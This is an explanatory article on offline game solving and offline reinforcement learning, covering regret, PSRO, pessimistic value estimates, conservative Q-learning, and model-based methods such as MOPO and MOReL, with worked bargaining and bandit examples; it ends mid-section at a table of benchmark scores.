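# Pessimistic value estimates in offline game solving

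## What is an offline game solver?

An offline game solver is a program that looks for an equilibrium of a game using only a fixed record of past play. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Most game solvers gather information by playing the game, often millions of times. An offline solver cannot play, so its estimates are unreliable for any strategy that the record barely covers. Pessimism, which means treating uncertain values as low, is a standard remedy when a single learner works from fixed data, and since about 2022 researchers have been trying to apply it to games.

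Suppose the record is a file of bargaining sessions between two negotiators who must divide some books, hats and balls. Each knows their own value for each item but can only guess the other's. They take turns proposing a division until one accepts, and if ten turns pass without a deal, both get nothing. The program has to work out from the file how each negotiator should bargain, without holding another session to test an idea. Nguyen and Wellman (2026) gave their solver this problem in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted the game from *Deal or No Deal?* by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), who paid crowd workers to hold 5,808 such negotiations in written English. NBER's *eBay Best Offer Bargaining Data* is far larger, covering 98 million listings from May 2012 to June 2013 and the offers and counteroffers made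 on them.

People usually work this way because real play costs too much. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Green and Plunkett (2023) trained an agent to bargain on eBay. They could not list millions of items or make millions of offers, so they trained it on records of past bargaining. In medicine the main problem is danger, since a half-trained program cannot be allowed to treat patients (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*). And for some games nobody can build a good simulator, a program that stands in for the real game. *Offline Equilibrium Finding* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of football and table tennis, where physics, weather and the limits of human bodies all affect play. Players of those games already prepare by watching old matches.

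### States, policies and returns

A state is a full description of the game at one moment. In the bargaining game, it includes the items, both players' private values, the turn number and the latest offer. An action is a move, such as proposing a division or accepting one. A policy gives the probability of each action in every situation a player may face. Game theorists call this a strategy, and the two words are interchangeable here. Since a negotiator sees only part of the state, their policy depends on what they have observed and done so far.

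After each action, the game moves to a new state and each player receives a reward, which may be zero. The return is a player's total reward over the game, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ. Nguyen and Wellman set γ to 0.99 per round, so a deal worth 8 points after five rounds counts for about 7.6.

A Markov game combines these parts: a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a reward function for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and the players' actions. With one player it becomes a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error. If π stands for everyone's policies together, then player i's utility is the expected return

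uᵢ(π) = E[ rᵢ,₀ + γ rᵢ,₁ + γ² rᵢ,₂ + … ],

where rᵢ,ₜ is the reward to player i at step t and E averages over chance, both in the game and in the policies.

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. General-sum games don't have this restriction. Bargaining is one example, because the buyer and seller have a surplus to share only if they reach a deal. A two-player zero-sum game has a single value, and an equilibrium strategy secures at least that value against any opponent. Green and Plunkett point out that in games that are not two-player zero-sum, a policy that does well against one opponent may do badly against another.

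### Regret and the duality gap

A best response is the strategy that earns a player most against fixed strategies of the others. In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. Regret measures how far a player is from that condition:

Regretᵢ(σ) = max over πᵢ of uᵢ(πᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ).

Here σ is the set of strategies the players are using, which may be randomised, and σ₋ᵢ is that set without player i's strategy. The first term is what player i could earn by deviating alone, and the second is what player i earns now.

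In a small invented game, a supplier sends either a padded bill or an honest one, and the buyer either pays it or demands an audit. Each outcome's value is the amount the buyer pays the supplier above cost. Auditing an honest bill yields 2 because the buyer owes a fee for the needless check.

| | Buyer pays | Buyer audits |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier pads | 3 | 0 |
| Supplier is honest | 1 | 2 |

When the supplier pads and the buyer pays, the supplier collects 3 and could get only 1 by switching to honesty, so the supplier's regret is 0. The buyer could cut the cost from 3 to 0 by auditing, so the buyer's regret is 3. The duality gap of a pair of strategies in a two-player zero-sum game is the sum of the two players' regrets, which here is 3. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) defines it equivalently as the most the first player could win against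 the second player's current strategy, minus the least the first player could win with their own current strategy. Here that is 3 − 0 = 3. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium.

If both players choose by tossing a fair coin, the average payment is 1.5. The supplier gets 1.5 from either choice and has no regret. Always paying would cost the buyer 2 on average, while always auditing would cost only 1, so the buyer's regret and the duality gap are both 0.5. If the supplier instead pads one bill in four and the buyer keeps tossing the coin, the gap falls to zero and the pair is an equilibrium, but the average payment is still 1.5. The average payment alone therefore doesn't show whether a pair of strategies is an equilibrium, because that depends on what each player could gain by deviating.

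In games with more than two players or general-sum payoffs, researchers still add up the players' regrets and call the total NashConv. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, note that game theorists more often use the largest single regret, which is the most any one player could gain by changing strategy.

### The record and its gaps

An offline dataset is a record of past play that the learner cannot add to. Each entry typically holds a state, the action or actions taken there, the rewards and the next state. The behaviour policy is the strategy, or set of strategies, that produced the record. Often nobody knows this policy exactly. The eBay file, for example, comes from many buyers and sellers, each with their own habits.

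Distributional shift is the mismatch between the situations in the dataset and those a new strategy would produce. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because a strategy must differ from the recorded ones to improve on them. Suppose every negotiator in the dataset opens with a roughly even split and settles by the third turn. If a new strategy opens by demanding everything except one hat, the dataset has no examples of how the other side would reply. If the other side refuses, the session may run to turn seven or eight, and the dataset has no examples of those turns either.

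The eBay agent is a clear example of this. During training, an agent will sometimes try an offer of $0. A real buyer would soon learn that this is a waste of time, but people don't make such offers, so Green and Plunkett had no data from which their model could learn that sellers refuse them. They therefore allowed the agent only offers that were common in the data. This mostly worked because eBay limits each side to three offers. They expect that in longer games, an exploring agent will reach unfamiliar states even when the dataset is large and varied.

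Longer games are also harder because one mistake can take a player off the recorded path for the rest of the game. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that imitates correct moves and makes mistakes at a rate ε on recorded states. Over H steps, the best available bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the learner can also collect correct moves for the states it reaches in its own play, the bound grows only as Hε.

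All of these problems would affect a single learner. In a game, changes in the other players' behavior can also cause distribution shift, and the learner does not control them. If the first negotiator keeps the policy it had in the file but the second starts refusing every opening offer, the first will reach turn five facing a string of refusals that no one recorded.

If every buyer in the billing game's data paid without an audit, the solver has only the left column of the table. Padding earns 3 and honesty earns 1, so padding is the best response to those buyers. Once buyers begin to audit, padding earns nothing. Li and colleagues make the same point about a table-tennis player who trains against an opponent's old matches, since a best response to past play may lose badly when the opponent changes style. Cui and Du proved that good data on one's own intended strategy, or even on the equilibrium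 itself, is therefore not enough.

### One iteration of PSRO

Many practical offline solvers adapt Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), a method for games that a computer can play freely. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced PSRO. A table like the one above works when each player has two tactics, but a bargaining policy is a complete plan for every offer and history, and no table could list all such policies. PSRO keeps a short list of policies for each player and treats the choice among them as a small game, called the empirical game. An empirical game is a payoff table over a finite set of strategies, with payoffs estimated by simulation or from data.

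PSRO can be used without a full statement of the game's rules. In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025), the analyst has no detailed description of the game and learns about it by running chosen strategies in a simulator.

Suppose the supplier's list in the billing game already contains padding and honesty, while the buyer's list contains only paying. One iteration then goes as follows.

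1. Fill in the empirical game. The solver plays each combination of listed policies many times and enters the average returns: 3 for padding against paying, 1 for honesty against paying. This step needs a simulator.
2. Choose a mixture. A component called the meta-strategy solver decides how often each player uses each listed policy. If it computes a Nash equilibrium of the small table, the supplier always pads and the buyer, with one policy on the list, always pays. The table is enough for this.
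3. Train a best response. For each player in turn, the solver holds the others to the mixture and trains a new policy by reinforcement learning, free to use any strategy in the full game. The buyer's training finds auditing, which cuts the cost from 3 to 0. The supplier's training finds nothing better than padding. This step needs a simulator.
4. Add the new policy to the list. Auditing joins the buyer's options and opens two empty cells, which the next iteration has to fill.

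Once those cells receive their values of 0 and 2, the Nash mixture is the equilibrium found earlier. No response improves on it, so the process stops. In larger games, the policies are neural networks and the best responses are approximate. Runs on Leduc poker, a small version of poker used in research, often exceed 100 iterations. The mixture also doesn't have to be an equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues found reason to give every listed policy some minimum probability, so that new responses do not fit one equilibrium too closely.

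PSRO requires a lot of simulation. In *Simulation-Free PSRO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider four players who each go from nine policies to ten. At 1,000 games per cell, filling in the new cells of the payoff table takes about 3.4 million games, while training one best response takes roughly 10,000. Their variant needs no separate games for the table, but it still trains best responses in the simulator, which they call indispensable for that step.

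In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) tried to make that training more efficient. Their solver plays the current mixture once, stores the games, and trains every player's response from the shared recording. Although they had a simulator, this step became an offline problem because games played under the current mixture may miss states that a true best response would visit. In the billing example, a recording of the mixture from step 2 shows padded bills and prompt payment but no audit, which is what the buyer needs to discover.

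### Estimates that no one can test

Steps 1 and 3 need a simulator, which a dataset alone does not provide. Li and colleagues replace it with a model trained on the dataset to predict next states and rewards. PSRO can then proceed as before, except that every payoff in the table is a prediction. Nguyen and Wellman used datasets of 500 to 2,000 recorded games and averaged 1,000 simulated games for each entry in the table. Averaging that many games removes most of the effect of luck, but simulating more games does not remove an error in the model, because the error recurs in all of them.

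Regret is harder to estimate offline than value. Even with a perfect simulator, a solver can rarely compute an exact best response in a large game, so the best deviation it finds gives only a lower bound on regret. Offline, the estimate is not even a bound, because the learned model may overstate or understate what the deviation earns. Nguyen and Wellman conclude that it is generally infeasible to verify offline that a proposed solution is an equilibrium. To measure the regret of their own solutions, they had to return to the real game and train new opponents there.

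The bargaining data illustrate what can go wrong with value alone. Lewis and colleagues trained one model to imitate the people in their dataset, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to bargain against that imitation. The agent averaged 7.1 points out of 10 to the imitation's 4.2. When Lewis and colleagues hired people to bargain with the agent, it averaged 4.3 to their 5.0, counting failed talks as zero. This was worse than the plain imitation, which had averaged 4.7 with people. An offline solver has to settle on its strategies before anyone can run such a test, and it has no live opponent against which to measure what a deviation would gain.

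## Why does assuming the worst help a single learner with fixed data?

Even without opponents, a learner has to choose among actions that its record covers unevenly. The simplest case is a bandit, a problem with one state and one decision, where each action gives a random reward. Suppose the record contains 1,000 trials of action A, which gave 0.5 every time, and one trial of action B, which gave 1. B's true reward is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.25. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses rewards like these to show how choosing the action with the highest recorded average fails.

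A learner that picks the highest average picks B and gives up 0.25 on every later play. B's lucky draw had only a one-in-four chance, but a dataset may contain many actions like B. With twenty of them and one trial of each, the chance that at least one gave a reward of 1 is above 99%. Although each action's average is unbiased on its own, the highest average is biased upward because luck helped make it the highest. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that for every dataset size of 500 or more, there are bandits in which picking the highest average loses nearly 0.3 in expectation, even though about 90% of the data are trials of the best action.

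A lower confidence bound corrects for this by subtracting a penalty that shrinks as trials accumulate:

LCB(a) = average reward of a − √( ln(2K/δ) / (2N(a)) ).

Here K is the number of actions, N(a) is the number of trials of action a, and δ is the accepted risk that some average misses its true value by more than its penalty. With two actions and δ = 0.05, the figures are:

| | Trials | Average | Penalty | Lower confidence bound |
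|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Action B | 1 | 1.00 | 1.48 | −0.48 |

The learner now picks A. It would have picked B if B had kept up an average of 0.75 for about 25 trials, because B's bound would then have passed A's.

### How an overestimate spreads

When a task has several moves, the learner must also estimate what each action leads to. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. For each recorded move from s to s′ with reward r, it shifts Q(s, a) towards the target

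r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The maximum ranges over every action in s′, including actions that nobody took there. Like the highest average in the bandit, it tends to be an overestimate. The target uses this maximum to update the value of the earlier state, which is called bootstrapping, so the overestimate carries over to that state.

Suppose that at turn five of a bargaining session, accepting the current offer is worth 5 points. A counter-demand that never appears in the data is worth 2, but the learner's neural network estimates it at 8. The learner values the state by its highest action estimate, so it overestimates the state by 3 points. With γ = 0.99, it also overestimates an opening move that always leads to this state by about 2.9 points, even if the data contain thousands of examples of that opening.

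Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a recursion in which the error at one move includes γ times the error at the next. A learner that could play would make the demand, see it fail and lower the estimate, but offline nothing corrects it. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, even describes such overestimates as benign for exploration when the learner can collect data.

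Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that only unfamiliar actions cause trouble during training. The next state s′ always comes from the dataset, so unfamiliar states appear only once the policy is in use. Their experiments show that unfamiliar actions alone can do a lot of damage. D4RL, the benchmark they used, contains recorded data mostly from simulated robots and scores random behaviour at about 0 and an expert at about 100. On one dataset from a running robot, soft actor-critic, a method designed for learners that can collect new data, scored −4.3, while plain imitation of the recorded actions scored 36.1.

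### Pessimistic value iteration

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extended the lower confidence bound to tasks with many steps. Its algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, handles a task of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, so when it reaches step h it already has V̂ₕ₊₁, an estimate of each possible next state's value. Let Tₕ(s, a) be the true expected reward for taking action a in state s plus the expected V̂ₕ₊₁ of the state that follows. The algorithm then does three things.

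1. It estimates Tₕ(s, a) from the data. Call the estimate T̂ₕ(s, a).
2. It subtracts a penalty Γₕ(s, a) to get Q̂ₕ(s, a) = T̂ₕ(s, a) − Γₕ(s, a), and trims the result to the range of possible returns, from 0 to H − h + 1.
3. In each state it chooses the action with the highest Q̂ₕ, and that highest value becomes V̂ₕ(s).

The penalty has to be large enough that, with high probability, T̂ₕ is within Γₕ of Tₕ for every state, action and step at once. When the states and actions fit in a table, the penalty can be based on counts. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses the product of a constant, H and a logarithmic factor, divided by √n, where n is the number of times the data contain that action in that state at that step. Bootstrapping still passes values back to earlier states, but the value passed back from a poorly covered action is now low.

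To see what this achieves, let π̂ be the policy the algorithm chooses and π* the optimal policy. The learner's loss is V* − V^π̂, the gap between their true values from the starting state. Adding and subtracting the learner's own estimate V̂ splits the loss in two:

V* − V^π̂ = (V̂ − V^π̂) + (V* − V̂).

The bracket (V̂ − V^π̂) is the amount by which the learner overrates its own policy, and (V* − V̂) is the amount by which it underrates the optimal one. Now let eₕ(s, a) = Tₕ(s, a) − Q̂ₕ(s, a), which is positive where the learner's estimate is too low. Following both brackets through the H steps gives the decomposition of Jin and colleagues:

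loss = − Σₕ E_π̂[eₕ] + Σₕ E_π*[eₕ] + Σₕ E_π*[Q̂ₕ(sₕ, π*) − Q̂ₕ(sₕ, π̂)].

E_π averages over the states and actions that policy π produces in the real task, and Q̂ₕ(s, π) is the average of Q̂ₕ over π's actions in s. The sum over π̂ is the main concern because the errors and π̂ come from the same data, so π̂ tends to reach states and actions whose values are overestimated. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation. The optimal policy doesn't depend on the data, so it has no such tendency.

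With a valid penalty, the spurious correlation drops out in the following way.

1. In every state π̂ takes the action with the highest Q̂ₕ, so Q̂ₕ(sₕ, π*) can never exceed Q̂ₕ(sₕ, π̂). The last sum is therefore zero or negative.
2. At any state and action, −eₕ = Q̂ₕ − Tₕ = (T̂ₕ − Tₕ) − Γₕ. Since T̂ₕ exceeds Tₕ by at most Γₕ, this is zero or negative too. (Trimming a negative estimate up to 0 is harmless, because Tₕ is never below 0.) The inequality holds everywhere, so it holds wherever π̂ goes, however thin the data are there.
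3. That leaves the errors along the optimal policy. There eₕ = (Tₕ − T̂ₕ) + Γₕ, which is at most 2Γₕ.

The result is

loss ≤ 2 Σₕ E_π*[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)].

This bound does not include penalties on actions that the optimal policy never takes. In the bandit, the best action, A, has a penalty of 0.047, so the learner loses at most about 0.09. With twenty actions like B instead of one, the bound rises only to about 0.12, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of actions. Without penalties, guaranteeing a small loss would also require controlling the errors along π̂. Nobody knows in advance which policy π̂ will be, so the usual solution is to require data that covers every policy.

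Jin and colleagues also proved that the remaining uncertainty is unavoidable in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known list of features. For any algorithm, there is such a problem and a dataset for which the expected loss is at least a constant fraction of the uncertainty along the optimal policy. Pessimistic value iteration matches this limit up to a logarithmic factor and factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

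### Data on one good policy are enough

Rashidinejad and colleagues turned the same idea into a measure of coverage. For a policy π, let d^π(s, a) be the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that π spends taking action a in state s. Let μ(s, a) be that pair's share of the dataset. The single-policy concentrability coefficient C^π is the smallest number for which

d^π(s, a) ≤ C^π μ(s, a) for every state s and action a.

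The coefficient for the optimal policy, written C*, is 1 if an optimal expert produced all the data. If C* is 10, everything the optimal policy does appears in the data at least a tenth as often as it would in that policy's own play. C* is infinite if the optimal policy ever takes an action that has no chance of appearing in the data. Many earlier analyses needed a finite coefficient for every policy, including bad ones.

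For bandits, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that choosing the action with the highest lower confidence bound has an expected loss of order √(C*/N), ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the size of the dataset. N/C* is roughly the number of trials of the best action, so trials of the other actions hardly matter. The guarantee also holds for any other action that the data cover, with C* replaced by that action's own coefficient. If the data lack the best action, the learner will still do nearly as well as the best action that the data cover well, without being told which one that is.

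A pessimistic learner can therefore outperform the people it learns from. Suppose one negotiator in ten follows a good policy and the rest bargain badly. The good policy's coefficient is then at most 10, so with enough data the learner can approach that policy's results. Imitating all the negotiators would mostly reproduce bad bargaining.

The theory is much less useful for predicting how much data a long task needs. For Markov decision processes with S states, the bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues is of order √(S C* / ((1 − γ)⁵ N)). With γ = 0.99 and S C* = 10, the bound falls to 1 point only after about 10¹¹ recorded moves. The number is probably this large partly because the proof is loose, since their lower bound for any algorithm has (1 − γ)³ in place of (1 − γ)⁵.

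### Conservative Q-learning

Counting visits works only if the same states recur. When the state is a camera image or a long bargaining history, almost every state in the dataset is unique, so a penalty based on √n is of little use. Kumar and colleagues' conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers doubtful value estimates without counting. It is also model-free, meaning it needs no learned simulator. MOPO and MOReL, two methods from the same year, learn a simulator and build the pessimism into it.

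CQL trains Q by minimising

α ( E[Q(s, a) for a from π] − E[Q(s, a) for a from the data] ) + ½ E[(Q(s, a) − target)²],

where the states s come from the dataset, π is the policy being learned and α sets the strength of the penalty. The squared term is ordinary Q-learning. The term in α pushes down the values of actions that π favours and pushes up the values of recorded actions. If Q is a table, setting the derivative to zero gives the new estimate:

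Q(s, a) = target − α ( π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1 ),

where β is the behaviour policy. Suppose the recorded negotiators made a certain demand 5% of the time and accepted otherwise, while the learned policy does each half the time. The demand's value drops by 9α and the value of accepting rises by about 0.5α. On average over the learned policy's actions, the estimate falls by about 4.3α.

This average cannot rise, whatever the two policies are. Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough to outweigh sampling error, the estimated value of the policy is at or below its true value in every recorded state. The estimates for individual recorded actions may still be too high. A stricter version leaves out the upward push and keeps every action's estimate below its true value, but Levine and colleagues note that its estimates tend to be too low.

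On D4RL in 2020, CQL did best where the data mixed several policies. For a hopping robot with data from both a random policy and an expert, it scored 110.5, and no other method in the comparison passed 12. Where a single mediocre policy produced the data, CQL roughly matched the best earlier methods, which explicitly kept the learned policy close to the behaviour policy.

### Reducing the excess

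CQL is now mostly a baseline for newer methods, and the papers introducing those methods report that it is too conservative even with the upward push. One likely reason is that the penalty in the table formula depends on an action's share of the data, not on the number of examples. An action with 5% of a million records gets the same penalty as one with 5% of a hundred, unless someone lowers α. Performance is also sensitive to α, as *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) shows for a walking robot.

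Kim and Oh keep CQL's penalty but change the target. The new target adds up rewards from up to five consecutive recorded steps and relies less on the estimated value of the next state. The learned values are then those of a mixture of the behaviour policy, with weight λ, and the learned policy, with weight 1 − λ. Unfamiliar actions influence these values less, so a small α is enough. Across 15 datasets from simulated running, hopping and walking robots, the method averaged 83 points to CQL's 67, but on one maze dataset it scored 69 to CQL's 84. Kim and Oh also warn that it may do worse on low-quality data, where a target tied to recorded behaviour is less helpful.

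Chen and Chen (2025), in *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace CQL's penalty. They move the target partway towards the current estimate for the policy's own action, which can correct values that are too low or too high. They also subtract an amount that grows with the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. Their analysis shows that strengthening these constraints widens the gap between learned and true values.

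Zhang and colleagues also use the lower confidence bound, but apply it to the choice of action. They train two Q networks and treat the difference between them as a sign of uncertainty. Before computing a target, they move the policy's next action a short distance in the direction that raises the lower confidence bound. The target then uses an action whose value is high but less uncertain. The move shrinks to zero as training goes on. Adding this step improved two existing offline methods on D4RL.

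### What pessimism cannot do

If the best action is missing from the data, no penalty will help the learner find it. The bandit algorithm of Rashidinejad and colleagues gives an untried action an average of 0 and a penalty of 1, so any action with a decent record scores higher.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) tested the downside of pessimism in a bandit with two arms. Their data covered only one arm, which gave a reward half the time. With a large enough penalty, the pessimistic learner stayed on that arm even when the other was far better. Their alternative trains an agent on many models that fit the data but make different predictions about the unseen arm. The agent learns to try that arm briefly during play and then keep whichever arm gives more reward. It did slightly worse than the pessimistic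 learner when the unseen arm was bad and much better when it was good. Each test lasted 100 pulls, which left time to make up for rewards lost while experimenting. On 33 benchmark datasets, a full version of the method performed about as well as leading conservative methods. On the more realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data or with medium-quality data of moderate coverage.

A penalty that is larger than necessary also discards good actions that the data do contain. In the opening example, an action averaging 0.75 needed about 25 trials to overtake A. Doubling the penalties would raise that to about 75. A larger penalty also loosens the loss bound, which is twice the penalty along the optimal policy. With a very large penalty, the rule picks the most common action, and with a very small one, it picks the action with the highest average. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that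 in bandits no single penalty setting is optimal for every dataset. When the best action makes up more than half the data, the error from picking the most common action shrinks exponentially with N. A penalty large enough to match that rate is too large for data in which the best action is rare.

All these guarantees also assume a fixed environment. Jin and colleagues allow any method of collecting data, even an adversarial one, as long as the recorded rewards and transitions come from the same decision process that the learner will face. In a game, the other players are part of that process, so it changes when they change strategy.

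## How does a solver exploit errors in a learned simulator?

A solver that cannot play the real game usually trains a simulator on the dataset and searches for strategies inside it. A strategy can score well there because it is good or because the simulator's errors inflate its score, and the search favours high scores in either case. Researchers call it model exploitation when the search favours a strategy because of these errors.

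Suppose 40 strategies are all worth 0, and the simulator misjudges each by an independent random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As in the bandit, the highest estimate is biased upward. It averages about 2.2, so the solver picks a strategy that appears to be worth about 2.2 but is worth 0. With 1,000 strategies, the average would be about 3.2. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its example with only three options, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

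Strategies usually differ in true value as well, and then part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement as

(1 − h²) σ κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and κ is the average maximum of that many standard normal draws (2.16 for 40). If the true values also have a standard deviation of 1, then h² is one half and σ is 1.41. The best-looking strategy appears to be 3.1 better than average and is really about 1.5 better. Searching still helps in this case, but half of the predicted gain is error. Reinforcement learning also searches far more than 40 policies, since every update moves the policy towards a higher predicted return.

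### Errors that grow with each step

A simulator predicts one step at a time and uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. A simulated run of play is known as a rollout. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a short proof of how far a rollout can drift in a deterministic environment. Let eₖ be the distance between the simulated and real states after k steps with the same actions. Each step adds a new error of at most ε. It also stretches the existing gap by at most a factor L, which measures how strongly the real environment separates two nearby states. Therefore

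eₖ₊₁ ≤ ε + L eₖ, which gives eₖ ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1, the bound is 0.1 after ten steps and 0.3 after thirty. With L = 1.2, it is 0.26 after ten steps and nearly 12 after thirty. The proof also assumes that the one-step error stays below ε at every state the rollout visits, but a dataset cannot guarantee this once the rollout has drifted away from recorded states.

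*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu et al., 2019) bounds the effect of simulator errors on returns. Even if the policy is the one that produced the data, the predicted return may exceed the true one by up to 2γ r_max ε/(1 − γ)², where r_max is the largest reward and ε now measures the error in the predicted probabilities. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 1%, that is 198 times the largest reward. The return itself can be at most 100 times the largest reward, so the guarantee is almost uninformative.

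Janner and colleagues responded with model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which starts each rollout from a recorded state and simulates only a few steps. They designed it for a learner that keeps playing and retrains the simulator on the new data. Several offline methods adopted the procedure, although they collect no new data to correct the simulator.

### MOPO: a penalty on doubtful predictions

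Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, added pessimism to MBPO by lowering the simulated reward wherever the simulator may be wrong. Their argument begins with an exact formula for the simulator's error about a policy π. Let η(π) be the policy's true return and η̂(π) its return in the simulator. Imagine play that follows the simulator for the first j steps and the real environment afterwards. Moving the switch one step later changes a single transition. Adding up these changes for every j leads from the true return to the simulated one:

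η̂(π) − η(π) = γ Σₜ γᵗ E[ G(sₜ, aₜ) ].

The average is over the states and actions that π produces in the simulator. G(s, a) is the expected true value of the next state the simulator predicts, minus the expected true value of the real next state.

Nobody can compute G offline, because it depends on true values. It does have a limit, however. No state can be worth more than r_max/(1 − γ), so G is at most that amount times the distance between the simulated and real probabilities of the next state. Suppose an error estimate u(s, a) is never smaller than this distance. MOPO then trains the policy in the simulator with the reward

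r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a), where λ = γ r_max/(1 − γ).

Let η̃(π) be the return under this penalised reward. It never exceeds the true return, so a policy that scores well in the penalised simulator must do at least as well in reality. Write U(π) for the total discounted u that π accumulates in the simulator. If π̂ is the policy MOPO chooses and π is any other policy, then

η(π̂) ≥ η̃(π̂) ≥ η̃(π) = η̂(π) − λU(π) ≥ η(π) − 2λU(π).

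The first inequality is the lower bound. The second holds because π̂ has the highest penalised return, and the last follows from the error formula in the other direction. As with pessimistic value iteration, the loss is at most twice the penalty along the comparison policy.

The λ in this theory is too large to use. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, it is 99, so an error estimate of about 0.01 cancels the largest possible reward. Yu and colleagues therefore tune λ instead. To compute the error estimate u, they train several neural networks that each predict a range of next states, and take the widest range. They acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee.

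MOPO beat unpenalised MBPO on 11 of 12 D4RL datasets, with an average score of 37 against MBPO's 24. It did poorly when a single mediocre policy had produced the data, perhaps because such data contain too few different actions to train a good simulator. Another test shows the benefit of using a simulator. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a robot learning to run and changed the reward so that it also had to jump. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward, while MBPO scored 2,971 and MOPO scored 4,017. The model-free offline methods in the comparison scored at most 1,070.

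### MOReL: ending play in unknown regions

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) replaced the gradual penalty with a boundary between "known" and "unknown" pairs of states and actions. A pair is known if the method can guarantee that the simulator's probabilities are within a distance α of the true ones. All other pairs are unknown, even where the simulator happens to be right. Taking an action in an unknown pair sends the simulated player to an extra state called HALT, where it stays forever and receives a reward of −κ at every step. In the bargaining game, a plan that relies on an unrecorded counter-demand at turn seven would therefore lead to HALT, even if the simulator predicts a generous reply.

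Suppose rewards lie between −R and R, κ equals R, and the simulator starts its games as the real environment does. If V(π) is a policy's true value and Vₚ(π) its value in the pessimistic simulator, then

Vₚ(π) ≤ V(π) + 2γRα/(1 − γ)²

Vₚ(π) ≥ V(π) − 2γRα/(1 − γ)² − (2R/(1 − γ)) E[γᵀ].

T is the first step at which the policy takes an unknown action in the real environment. The first line limits exploitation, because a policy can be overrated only through small errors in the known region. The second line limits how much a policy can be underrated. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, its last term is 190 for a policy that enters the unknown region at step 5, but only 1.3 for one that enters it at step 500. Kidambi and colleagues proved that no offline method can do much better in the worst case if the optimal policy leaves the region covered by the data.

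In practice, the method trains four simulators and treats an action as unknown when any two predictions differ by more than a threshold. Without HALT, the same planner at first did about as well as earlier offline methods, but its real performance on the hopping, running and walking robots fell after a few hundred more updates. This is what one would expect from model exploitation, since more optimisation made the policy worse. With HALT, performance rose almost steadily, and the value in the pessimistic simulator never went far above the real return.

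Kidambi and colleagues report an average of 64 for MOReL on D4RL and 37 for MOPO, although MOPO scored higher on all four datasets from the running robot. Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty has one advantage in principle, which is that a policy can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses MOReL's terminal state but gives it a reward of zero. That discourages a player only if continuing would earn more than zero. In a game with losses, such as poker, a player in a bad position would gain by reaching the terminal state.

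### When short rollouts cause the failure

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether simulator error is the whole problem by replacing the learned simulator with the true dynamics and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. This left no uncertainty about the dynamics, so every simulator-based penalty became zero. The table gives the paper's D4RL scores for MOBILE, the leading penalty method at the time, and for RAVL, the alternative the paper proposes. The data mix a mediocre policy with an expert.

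| Robot | MOBILE, learned simulator | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 108 | 85 | 109 |
| Hopping | 113 | 6 | 107 |
| Walking | 115 | 8 | 104 |

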